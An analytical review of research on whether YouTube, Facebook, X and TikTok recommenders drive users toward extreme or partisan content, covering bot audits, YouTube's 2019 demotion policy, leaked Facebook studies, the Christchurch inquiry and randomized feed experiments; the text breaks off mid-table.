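Hosseinmardi and her co-authors conclude that recommendations play, "if anything, a moderating role". Whether that follows depends on what they compared. On his web page for *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, co-author Amir Ghasemian writes the comparison as Y(0) − Y(1), where Y(0) is what the real user watched and Y(1) is what they would have watched if they had followed only recommendations.

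Neither real viewing nor recommender-only viewing shows what a user would watch without a recommender. Reissman and Gardiner write that some of the bots "completely ignored" recommendations. The control bot did, since it replayed a fixed list of videos, but the person who originally watched those videos had used YouTube normally and may have found many of them through recommendations. In the earlier Nielsen panel, as many as 44% of far-right views may have come from recommendations.

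Suppose a far-right viewer's videos average 0.20 and the "up next" bot's average 0.10. The study would record a preference of 0.10 and conclude that the recommender is a moderating influence. Whether that is correct depends on what the same person would have watched if YouTube had offered only search and subscriptions. If those videos would have averaged 0.25, the recommender did moderate the person's viewing. If they would have averaged 0.12, the recommender made the person's viewing considerably more partisan, but the study would still have recorded a preference of 0.10.

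The second case could easily arise on a site that offers lists of recommended videos. If three of the 20 videos in a sidebar are far right, a bot that picks at random will usually play something milder, while a viewer who wants far-right videos will click one of the three. The recommendations are moderate on average, yet they introduce this viewer to far-right channels that they might never have found by searching.

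Hosseinmardi acknowledged in an interview with Analytics at Wharton (2024) that only the platforms could create an environment without algorithmic influence. She and her colleagues instead examined what people would experience if they had no preferences or agency of their own. Their results show that users' choices make viewing more partisan than recommendations alone would, but not how partisan those users' viewing would be without recommendations.

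MIT CSAIL's *The Personalization Experiment* comes closer to the missing comparison. Volunteers install a browser extension that records which videos they click and can replace some of their personalized YouTube suggestions with generic ones. This tests the effect of personalization on people who still choose what to watch. It would not measure the effect of having a recommender compared with having none, because the generic suggestions are also recommendations.

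### Where preferences come from

The "preference" measured by this comparison may itself come partly from earlier recommendations. The bots used real people's histories from 2021 and 2022, when many of those people had probably been using YouTube for years. If earlier recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos, the subtraction would count that taste as the person's own. In principle, a recommender could radicalize someone in 2017, and the comparison could still show it having a moderating effect on them in 2023.

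Hosseinmardi and her co-authors recognize this feedback loop in their introduction, but their design begins measuring only after the loop has been running for some time. Morosini and colleagues avoided the problem in their audit of X by using AI-controlled accounts with fixed personas, which the platform could not have influenced. These accounts are less realistic, however, because their tastes came from a written description instead of a real person's history.

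Experiments on real users show that changing recommendations can change what people watch. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) first had 8,600 bots replay the viewing histories of 215 Americans. Each bot then played some videos from reliable, politically balanced news channels, so the researchers could measure how many of these videos it took to change the recommendations.

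The researchers then recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users for a month. After a week of ordinary use, a browser extension played balanced news videos in a hidden tab for one group for two weeks. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and a third group's YouTube stayed the same.

The hidden videos led YouTube to recommend more news, and users watched more of it, even after the extension stopped playing the hidden videos. Users' recommendations and viewing also became less one-sided, especially among conservatives. The banner had no observable effect on viewing. Yu and colleagues found that recommendations influenced later news viewing more than news viewing influenced later recommendations.

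This result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the demand account, in which people watch what they already wanted and the recommender only delivers it. It conflicts less with the claim that far-right viewing depends on demand, because many people will watch a news video if it is offered, whereas a white nationalist video appeals to few. The experiment also moved people toward balanced news, so it shows that YouTube's recommender can influence what people watch, but not that it leads anyone to extremes.

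Even very small changes to recommendations can matter if the recommender learns from them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign that researchers ran with a platform that served its average user around 400 videos a day. The campaign changed at most one recommendation in 400, yet total usage rose by about 2% and night-time usage by nearly 15% during the campaign week. Some of the increase lasted for several weeks because the recommender adapted to the intervention. These figures measure time spent, not politics, but they suggest that a person's viewing history is a poor record of what they would have wanted without recommendations.

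### How far the results extend

The preprint drew its conclusion about YouTube in general. The journal version limits it to the period after YouTube's 2019 changes, because nobody outside the company can recreate the earlier recommender and run bots on it.

The researchers list several other limits. The panel covered only desktop browsing, and Hosseinmardi told Analytics at Wharton that extending the method to phones would not be straightforward. The partisan scores applied to whole channels, not individual videos. The main results leave out the about 20% of videos that had no score, though the researchers also ran the analysis with estimated scores.

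The bots also worked much faster than people. They watched each video for half as long as the real user had, up to ten minutes, and halved the breaks between videos, so several months of viewing took two or three days. The researchers doubt this made a meaningful difference but cannot rule it out. The faster pace could matter if YouTube considers how long ago someone watched a video as well as how many they have watched since.

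A platform may also detect the bots. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that TikTok banned five of the study's bots toward the end of the audit and 15 more after it finished. The paper recommends checking accounts after an audit, since a restricted account may no longer receive normal recommendations. It also reports that earlier TikTok audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings dated quickly. YouTube has begun to rebuild parts of its system around large language models since Hosseinmardi and her co-authors ran their bots in early 2023.

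The method is also harder to apply to continuous feeds. On YouTube, a bot can remove the user's choice by always playing the top suggestion. TikTok already plays the top suggestion for everyone, so a bot there has to withhold the reactions that train the recommender, such as likes and shares.

Some later audits have therefore used different counterfactuals. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* estimated which videos TikTok would have recommended if it had relied only on visible measures of engagement, such as views, likes and shares, and compared their political balance with that of the videos its bots received. This helps separate a partisan tilt in the ranking from one that comes from popularity, but it doesn't isolate the user's own taste.

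*PersonaAct* (2026) is closer to the forgetting test. Its simulated users learn from real people's behaviour how long to watch a short video and whether to like, comment on or share it. After a period of normal use, each one reverses its tastes, engaging most with what it used to skip. A larger change in the feed's mix of topics after the reversal indicates that the filter bubble is easier to escape.

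## Evidence from company records, the years before 2019 and individual cases

Much of the best evidence for the demand account dates from after 2019, the year YouTube began to demote borderline videos. Chen and colleagues recorded people's browsing in 2020, and Hosseinmardi and her co-authors ran their counterfactual bots in 2023. Chaslot, Tufekci and Caleb Cain had described an earlier version of the recommender. Both sides could be right about different years if the earlier version led people toward extreme videos and YouTube then fixed it.

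### What YouTube changed in 2019

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules ("borderline content") or could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the Earth is flat and false accounts of the 9/11 attacks. It expected the change to affect less than 1% of the videos on the site and planned to start with a small set in the United States. People could still find these videos through search, and YouTube could still recommend them to a channel's subscribers.

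YouTube later published two figures for the effect, the first in *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) and the second in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*. They measure different things, though people often quote them interchangeably.

| | June 2019 | December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported drop | Over 50% | 70% on average |
| Unit | Views | Watch time |
| Route to the video | Recommendations | Recommendations from channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to |
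| Country | United States | United States |
| Dates compared | Before and after the January change | 17 September to 14 October 2019, against January 2019 |

Neither figure covers all viewing of borderline videos. Suppose people watched 100 hours of them in January, and 40 of those hours came from recommended videos on channels they didn't subscribe to. A 70% drop would cut those 40 hours to 12, and if nothing else changed, total viewing would fall to 72 hours, a drop of only 28%. YouTube did not publish the totals, though it said borderline content made up a fraction of 1% of US viewing.

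These videos also differ from those in most studies of radicalization. Flat-earth videos, for example, may be borderline without being far right. YouTube had already restricted white supremacist videos in 2017 by limiting recommendations, comments and sharing, and the company says views of them fell by an average of 80%. In June 2019 it banned videos that claim one group is superior in order to justify discrimination, including those that glorify Nazi ideology.

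Munger and Phillips found that alt-right viewing fell from the middle of 2017. They tentatively attributed the fall to viewers leaving for more mainstream conservatives, but the 2017 restrictions may also help explain it.

### Measurements from outside

Outside researchers also tracked the change. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) collected more than eight million recommendations between October 2018 and February 2020 for *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*. Each day, their program opened the latest video from each of about 1,100 popular news and information channels and recorded the first 20 "watch next" suggestions. It did not log in, so the suggestions were not personalized. The researchers kept the 1,000 most frequently recommended videos from each day.

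The researchers trained a classifier to estimate the chance that a video promoted a conspiracy theory, using its title, description, tags, transcript and comments. In tests, 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of the conspiratorial videos. They then weighted each flagged video's recommendations by that chance, so 100 recommendations of a video with a 0.7 chance counted as 70 conspiratorial recommendations.

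By this measure, the conspiratorial share of recommendations peaked at almost 10% at the end of 2018. It fell steadily from April 2019 and briefly reached 3% around the start of June, which is broadly consistent with YouTube's figures. When the researchers gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, which more people see, the share peaked at about 6%. It was lowest in May, then rose until it was only 40% below its level when YouTube announced the policy.

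The choice of starting month affects all of these comparisons. YouTube used January 2019 as its baseline, just after conspiracy recommendations had surged, so a comparison with a quieter month would have given a smaller drop. Faddoul and colleagues began collecting data in October 2018, so they cannot show what was normal before then.

YouTube appears to have mainly demoted whole channels. Ten channels that together had supplied more than 20% of conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 supplied less than 0.5% afterwards. The share from five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. Faddoul and colleagues suspect that YouTube had exempted these larger channels from demotion.

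Part of that rise may be classifier error. In *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020) found 28 of the flagged videos on mainstream news channels. Most were about UFOs, including one titled "Neil deGrasse Tyson: UFO doesn't mean aliens".

Buntain and colleagues wanted to know whether demotion on YouTube also reduced sharing elsewhere. They collected links to YouTube from 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit posts, covering roughly four months on either side of the January announcement. For each type of video, they estimated:

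ln(shares today + 1) = a × ln(all YouTube links today + 1) + b × ln(shares yesterday + 1) + c × after + d × days since the announcement

"After" is 0 before the announcement and 1 from that day on. A negative c would mean that sharing fell immediately, and a negative d would mean that it fell gradually.

| Type of video | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy videos flagged by Faddoul and colleagues | Fell gradually | Fell gradually |
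| All videos from Rebecca Lewis's list of political influencers | Fell gradually | Fell gradually |
| All videos from 80 conspiracy channels | No significant change | Rose at once by about 16% |
| Mainstream news | Rose gradually | Rose at once and gradually |

The declines were about 0.7% a day for the conspiracy videos and 0.3% a day for the influencers.

The result for conspiracy videos is weaker than it looks because a video could get onto the list only if YouTube recommended it heavily. Once YouTube stopped recommending conspiracy videos, fewer new ones would have qualified, so shares of listed videos could fall even if people shared as many conspiracy videos as before. The two lists of channels do not have this problem, but they gave opposite results on Reddit.

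The finding on political influencers is more relevant to radicalization. Buntain and colleagues cite a Queensland University of Technology report that found these influencers' share of recommendations fell from 7.8% in early February 2019 to 0.4% later that month. Such an abrupt fall suggests that YouTube made a deliberate change. People then shared the influencers' videos less, though Buntain and colleagues point out that shares aren't views and that other events could have contributed.

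### What the drop implies about earlier years

When a site stops recommending a type of video, views from recommendations almost inevitably fall sharply. The fall shows that the old recommender sent people to these videos, but not that they would otherwise have missed them. Testing that requires data on total viewing. If the same people found the same videos through search, the recommender had mostly saved them time. If total viewing fell almost as much as viewing from recommendations, many people had been watching because YouTube offered the videos.

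YouTube's 2017 figure is therefore more informative than the better-known later ones, because it covers all views of the restricted videos, however people reached them. An 80% fall would be surprising if most of the audience had been determined to watch white supremacist videos. But YouTube also limited comments and sharing at the same time, and some viewers may have moved to other sites.

Total viewing would fall when YouTube turned off recommendations of extreme videos even if the recommender had offered them only to people who already liked them. A fall would therefore not show that the recommender had led users down a rabbit hole.

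Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no drift toward far-right videos within sessions in the Nielsen panel they studied in 2020. This is a more direct check because three of the panel's four years came before the 2019 change, so some of the evidence that user demand drives far-right viewing predates it.

If recommendations had led many users down a rabbit hole before 2019, these desktop records would probably show it, but they could miss a few thousand receptive people whom an early recommender introduced to the far right, as Cain says happened to him.

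### Facebook's internal research

Platforms can see which recommendations real users accept. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes a 2016 internal presentation by Monica Lee, a Facebook researcher. She had found extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups on the site. According to the presentation, Facebook's recommendation tools were responsible for 64% of all joins to extremist groups, mostly through the "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover" features.

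This is some of the strongest evidence for the critics, because it shows both what the recommender offered and what people accepted. After someone joins a group, its posts may appear in their feed for months, and a later study of their browsing might count those posts as content they had chosen.

The 64% figure is still hard to interpret without a baseline, which Horwitz and Seetharaman do not give. If recommendations also produced 64% of joins to gardening groups, Facebook's tools were promoting groups of every kind, but if they produced only 30%, extremist groups depended on recommendations far more than gardening groups did. The presentation also doesn't show how many people would have found an extremist group without a recommendation. A company spokeswoman told the reporters that Facebook had learned a lot since 2016 and had strengthened its policies.

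The same reporters describe how a small number of very active users influenced what everyone else saw. These users were far more partisan than average, and some accounts were active for up to 20 hours a day. In 2017 a team led by Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommender, proposed reducing the spread of content that these users favoured disproportionately. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, approved the change but cut its weighting by 80%.

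The scoring system Facebook introduced in 2018 helps explain why such users mattered. According to CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*, a like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare earned five, and a comment earned 15. One person who commented on 100 posts therefore contributed as many points as 1,500 people who each liked one post. D'Ignazi and colleagues later produced a similar effect in their experiment with news rankings.

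The scoring details come from thousands of pages that lawyers for Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave to Congress in 2021. The best known of these documents is a July 2019 study, "Carol's Journey to QAnon". QAnon is a conspiracy theory based on anonymous posts by someone claiming access to government secrets. A Facebook researcher created an account for "Carol Smith", a fictional conservative American, and engaged only with what Facebook recommended.

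Vice's *Facebook's algorithm spread QAnon content to new users* reports that the test accounts began by following a few verified or high-quality conservative pages, such as those of Fox News and Donald Trump. Facebook recommended polarizing pages to them within a day, conspiracy content within two days, and a QAnon page or group in less than a week.

Carol's account started from ordinary conservative pages, so its recommendations did become more extreme. But the study used very few accounts and, like other audits, cannot show how many real Fox News viewers would have followed a recommended QAnon page.

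Another test account, for a fictional liberal named "Karen Jones", received partisan but hardly extremist memes that mocked the Republican senator Mitch McConnell as "Moscow Mitch". A test account in India received so much violent material about clashes with Pakistan that the researcher reported seeing more images of dead people in three weeks than in a lifetime.

Facebook told CBS News that the Carol study helped inform its decision to remove QAnon from the platform. In CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation*, the company called the leaked files a "curated selection" that misrepresented its work. The concern is reasonable, because a whistleblower has more reason to copy alarming studies than reassuring ones, but Facebook could address it by releasing the remaining files.

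### Twitter's comparison of two feeds

Unlike Facebook's 64% figure, Twitter's randomized experiment had a baseline, a chronological feed that nearly two million daily active accounts still used. Huszár and colleagues examined tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020.

Far-left and far-right parties, including Vox in Spain, the AfD and Die Linke in Germany, and the National Rally and La France Insoumise in France, generally gained less from Twitter's ranking than their moderate rivals did. Because Twitter assigned feeds to users at random, this is better evidence of who benefits from ranking than any audit provides.

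A personalized feed can amplify a far-right party less than a moderate one and still help it reach many more people than a chronological feed would. For example, it might double the moderate party's reach and increase the far-right party's by half.

The news results were less clear. Huszár and colleagues used two sets of ratings to classify news outlets by political bias. The personalized feed favoured partisan outlets over centrist ones under one set, but strongly left-wing outlets gained relatively little under the other. The researchers stress that partisan reporting is not the same as extreme ideology.

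They also warn that the two groups of users were not fully separate. People with chronological feeds still saw tweets that users of the personalized feed had passed on, which probably made the differences look smaller than they were. Elected parties are also a poor stand-in for white nationalists, who rarely hold seats in parliament.

The measure could also miss an effect on a small group of users, because it counts how many people a party reached, not how many of its tweets each person saw. If the ranker showed a party's 1,000 most devoted followers 50 of its tweets a day instead of five, the party's reach would not change.

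Averages and counts of people reached can hide concentrated exposure. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu describes an example from Meta, Facebook's owner, in University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Olivier Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues examined 231 million adult US Facebook accounts in 2020. Sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught posting falsehoods supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw. But for the most exposed 2.5% of accounts, nearly six million, they supplied about 60% of the political and social content seen from pages and groups.

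These data concern falsehoods, not extremism, and do not show whether the content was there because of ranking or because of the users' own choices. Rizoiu adds that the count leaves out any source the fact-checkers had not identified.

### The Christchurch attacker

On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The country's Royal Commission of Inquiry concluded that he already intended to commit a terrorist attack when he moved there in August 2017. Any part YouTube played in forming that intention therefore came before the platform's 2019 changes.

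He told the Commission that he did not often comment on extreme right-wing sites and that YouTube was a far more significant source of information and inspiration for him. The Commission found this consistent with its other evidence, which indicated that he used YouTube substantially more than discussion boards such as 4chan and 8chan. He had also posted YouTube links in a far-right Facebook group and a gaming chat room.

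After the Commission reported, YouTube said that it had already removed channels named in the report and limited recommendations of borderline content, according to The Daily Dot.

The Commission had only part of his online history. He had removed the hard drive from his computer, and investigators never found it. The Commission's passage on his use of YouTube does not specify whether he found the videos through recommendations, searches or links from other people. The passage is evidence that YouTube hosted material that mattered to him, but we can learn very little from it about the recommender.

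His own account is also doubtful. Wilson, Renner and colleagues (2024), in *Christchurch terrorist discussed attacks online a year before carrying them out*, attribute four years of 4chan posts to him, including two from 2018 in which he said he planned to attack. In RNZ's *Christchurch attacks 5 years on*, they argue that the 4chan community was important to his radicalization. If they are right, he commented on extremist forums far more than he admitted, and the Commission may have overestimated YouTube's importance relative to 4chan's.

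Two of the researchers, Chris Wilson and Michal Dziwulski, have since published a book that traces his radicalization over five years. In 1News' *Chch mosque attack inquiry asked the wrong question, researchers say* (2026), they argue that officials narrowed the Commission's scope within weeks of the attack.

The Commission also traced his racist views to age 12 (RNZ, *Christchurch gunman's racist views traced to when he was 12*). He was 28 at the time of the attack, so those views began before YouTube existed. This only partly supports the demand account, because very few children with racist views become terrorists. The Commission attributed his radicalization to the far-right material he consumed while isolated.

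A case like this can show that a path to violence is possible and in what order events happened, but not how often the same videos had no such effect. Suppose 500,000 people watch a far-right channel and one of them commits an attack. His viewing history could be identical whether the channel persuaded him or attracted him when he was already planning violence. Heavy use of YouTube is also unremarkable in itself, because most adults use the site.

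A case history would be more useful with a dated record of every recommendation the person received, including those they ignored. Researchers could then compare that person with people who had similar views and habits but received different recommendations. Even Caleb Cain's log lacks this information, which usually only the platforms could supply.

### Legal access to platform data

Until recently, outsiders could study such records only if a company agreed. The Meta study was a collaboration between academics and the company. Twelve of its 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, but the lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text. According to the University of Technology Sydney, the project's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission" and warned against using it as a model.

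The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to access data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and X. Qualified researchers can ask a platform directly for data that are already public, such as posts and their view counts.

To get private data, researchers apply to a national regulator, which for YouTube is Ireland's. They must be independent of commercial interests and explain how their project would help people understand or reduce "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to public security or elections. If the regulator approves, it requests the data from the platform, which can ask for changes to the request to protect security or trade secrets.

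The detailed rules for private data took effect in October 2025. Their examples of what researchers may request include records of what individual users saw and engaged with, the data behind personalized recommendations, and the results of companies' own experiments. Researchers could use these to work out how often people accept extreme recommendations and whether total viewing falls when a platform stops making them.

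The main studies of extreme content do not yet use such records. The YouTube studies use data from before the rules took effect. Pecher and colleagues ran part of their TikTok audit in January 2026, but they still relied on bots.

The law may also have come too late to settle the argument about YouTube's pre-2019 recommendations, because researchers can obtain logs from those years only if the company kept them.

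## Whether changing the feed changes people's opinions

A platform's logs can show which recommendations people accept, but not whether the videos and posts change anyone's mind. Since 2020, several teams have tested this in randomized experiments on Facebook, Instagram, X and an imitation of YouTube. Most of the experiments found little or no change in political attitudes, but two on X found changes.

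Many of the surveys measured affective polarization, which is dislike of the opposing political side, not disagreement on policy. One common measure is the "feeling thermometer", on which people rate the other party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (s.d.) so they can compare questions with different scales. If people's thermometer ratings have an s.d. of 20 degrees, an effect of 0.1 s.d. is a change of two degrees.

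### An imitation of YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments that Naijia Liu and 11 co-authors ran with 8,883 Americans between 2021 and 2024, using a video site they built to look like YouTube. In the first three, each person watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then kept choosing the next video from four recommendations, for up to five videos.

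The recommendations came from YouTube, but the researchers changed the mix. One group got slanted recommendations, with three on the same side as the video they had just watched and one on the other side. The other group got two from each side. People who already leaned left or right on the issue started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. Everyone answered policy questions about a week beforehand and again immediately afterwards. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

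The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals who got them chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals who got balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose liberal videos 12 points less often. In one experiment, slanted recommendations increased watch time by 7.3 minutes among moderates who started with a liberal video. In another, they reduced it by 4.9 minutes among moderates who started with a conservative video. These differences are large relative to the average session of 23 minutes.

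The recommendations barely changed people's attitudes. The researchers could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04 on the policy score, depending on the experiment. After they corrected for the number of tests, only two effects on policy attitudes were significant, both in the third experiment, on the minimum wage. Slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 in the conservative direction and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05.

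One step on a five-point question equals 0.25 on this scale, so a shift of 0.05 is equivalent to one person in five moving one step on every question while nobody else changes. That would be notable for 23 minutes of viewing if it were consistent, but the second experiment used the same issue and found no such effect.

The starting video had a clearer effect than the recommendations. Among moderates with slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. In each of the first three experiments, Liu and colleagues estimated that the starting video's effect was two or three times as large as the smallest recommendation effect they could reliably detect. The survey could therefore detect persuasion, which makes the lack of an effect from the recommendations more believable.

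However, the recommendations didn't change people's viewing much. Each person made at most four choices, so a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points comes to between a quarter and a half of one video. Watching an extra half a video about the minimum wage is unlikely to have a large effect on anyone's politics.

The fourth experiment tested the rabbit-hole effect directly by showing 1,032 people videos about the minimum wage in a fixed order. Some sequences stayed equally extreme throughout, while others became more extreme. Almost 90% of participants said they had learned something, but the increasingly extreme sequences had no detectable effect on the attitudes of liberals, moderates or conservatives.

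This experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The researchers divided participants into eight groups by their views and the sequence they watched, so each group had roughly 85 to 170 people if the groups were equal in size. An extreme argument about the minimum wage is also very different from white nationalist propaganda. Liu and colleagues considered white nationalism and vaccine scepticism as topics but avoided them for ethical reasons.

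The researchers defend the short sessions by pointing to a decade of persuasion experiments in the journal that published their study. The median participant in those experiments saw the persuasive material for 101 seconds, and many of the studies still found strong effects. This is a fair answer to the objection that 23 minutes is too short to change an opinion at all, but it doesn't address Tufekci's concern about what happens when people return to the site day after day. The researchers accept that they can't rule out effects of long exposure, or effects on a small and very susceptible group.

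A longer experiment gave a similar result. Yu and colleagues led real YouTube users to watch more news, but Liu and colleagues report that this had no detectable effect on the users' attitudes.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Academics worked with Meta on a much larger set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of turning ranking off. From 24 September to 23 December, some consenting users had a chronological feed, while others kept the ranked one.

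Iyer (2023) explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the chronological feed changed people's experience considerably. Users spent much less time on the two platforms and liked, commented and reshared less. On Facebook, posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of what people saw to 48.1%. Uncivil content fell by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds.

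After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, disagreement on issues, knowledge of the election or political participation.

This result is hard to interpret because the chronological feed changed several things at once. People saw fewer insults, which might have made them less hostile, but also more untrustworthy posts, which might have made them more hostile, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Iyer also reports that people with chronological feeds spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some of them had replaced one ranked feed with another.

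Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, made a narrower change over the same three months. They left ranking on for 23,377 Facebook users, but for a randomly chosen half they moved down every post from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what this half saw (92 posts on an average day), compared with 53.7% (143 posts) for the other half.

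The researchers measured eight attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. None changed significantly, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations (s.d.) or more in either direction. Seven of the eight estimates were no larger than 0.03 s.d. The eighth, 0.056 s.d., suggested that people who saw fewer like-minded posts judged candidates and voted slightly more in line with their ideology, the opposite of what the echo-chamber theory predicts. The researchers also found no significant effects in 272 tests on subgroups, such as people with extreme views or little political knowledge.

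This is strong evidence that Facebook could not have reduced polarization much in late 2020 by showing people fewer posts from their own side. One likely reason is that political content made up only about 7% of what the median user saw. At 267 posts a day, the average in the comparison group, that is about 18 political posts, of which around ten would come from like-minded sources. Cutting those ten by a third removes only three or four posts a day. People also partly compensated, since they were more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

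The experiment is weaker evidence about how polarization arises. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content because they thought increasing it would be unethical, and they point out that an increase might have a larger effect than a reduction. They also could not measure how years of earlier Facebook use had affected participants. The results were similar for recent and long-time users, but even the newest had used the site before the experiment began.

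In a third experiment, the researchers removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. According to Iyer, those people saw less political news and less from untrustworthy sources, but their polarization did not change significantly. Their support for political violence, which few of these experiments measured, did not change significantly either.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

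Meta changed its ranking while these experiments were running. Around the election it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, many intended to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures. People in the comparison group had used an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking for much of the experiment, so readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation.

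To estimate how much this mattered, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on views of more than a thousand news sources. They found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

Guess and colleagues reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ranked feed would have had about 59. Without the emergency measures, it might have had 78 (59 ÷ 0.76), a reduction of 22% instead of 41%. This correction is rough, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the emergency measures did not cover the whole experiment. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that election misinformation may have surged before the vote, which would exaggerate the fall they measured.

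The objection therefore weakens the misinformation finding most. It weakens the polarization finding less, but still limits what that finding covers. The experiment compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that Meta had partly cleaned up, so it can't show whether Facebook's usual ranking makes people more polarized. The objection applies less to the like-minded experiment because both groups used the ranked feed, and the emergency measures would have affected both.

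Guess and colleagues had already accepted in their article that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Two of their co-authors later agreed, in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (González-Bailón and Lazer, 2025), that companies have too much power over access to data, but they strongly rejected the charge that the wider project let Meta control how the researchers coded their variables. Their critics responded in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that academics who rely on a platform's own classifiers and categories make their findings harder to replicate, and they raised the emergency measures again.

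Both sides have a point. Nyhan and colleagues published their analysis plan before they received the data, and Meta could not block the results. But it did not have to announce ranking changes in advance, and the public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 measures took effect or what they did.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by working independently of the platform. Tucker and Allen (2025) explain in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that field experiments on platform features generally need cooperation from companies, which rarely give it. Joshua Tucker had helped lead the academic side of the Meta project.

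*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension instead. The extension intercepted each participant's ranked "For You" feed on X and reordered the posts within about three seconds. The participants were 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024 and whose feeds contained at least some politics.

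A language model scored every political post on eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, including contempt for the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four of the eight. Before they changed the feeds, hostile posts made up about a third of the political posts people saw and roughly a tenth of all posts.

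After three days of normal use, the researchers reordered feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts that fitted the user's politics. Each experiment had a comparison group with unaltered feeds.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
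|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth toward the other party, surveyed afterwards | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Margin of error (95%) | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Change in warmth, surveyed within the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |

Piccardi and colleagues calculate that American partisans' feelings toward each other would normally take about three years to cool by the amount the experiment changed them. The comparison gives a sense of scale but could mislead, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended and nobody knows whether the change lasted another week. The effects on emotion seem to have been brief, since people reported more anger and sadness while scrolling through extra hostile posts but not in the final survey.

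The margins of error around both effects extend almost to zero, so either effect could be very small. It is reassuring that the two experiments found effects in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, and that the surveys within the feed matched those taken afterwards. Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience on X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

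A 23% increase in hostile posts changed people's feelings roughly as much as a 91% reduction did. This is consistent with what Nyhan and colleagues suspect, that adding divisive content has a larger effect than removing it. But the two experiments involved different posts, and the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the suspicion is correct.

The experiment is direct evidence of how hostile posts affect people, but only indirect evidence of how X's ranking affects them, because the researchers reordered the feed by their own rule. X's recommender may or may not favour the same posts.

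### Switching X's ranking on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own ranking. In 2023 users could choose between the ranked "For You" feed and a chronological "Following" feed, so the researchers did not need the company's help. They paid people to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer, after Elon Musk bought the platform but about a year before he endorsed Donald Trump.

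Of the 4,965 Americans who finished the experiment, 76% had been using the ranked feed beforehand and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of turning ranking on as well as turning it off, which the Facebook experiments could not do. The table shows what percentage of each group gave each answer or followed such an account at the end of the experiment.

| | Started chronological, stayed | Started chronological, switched to ranked | Started ranked, stayed | Started ranked, switched to chronological |
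|---|---|---|---|---|
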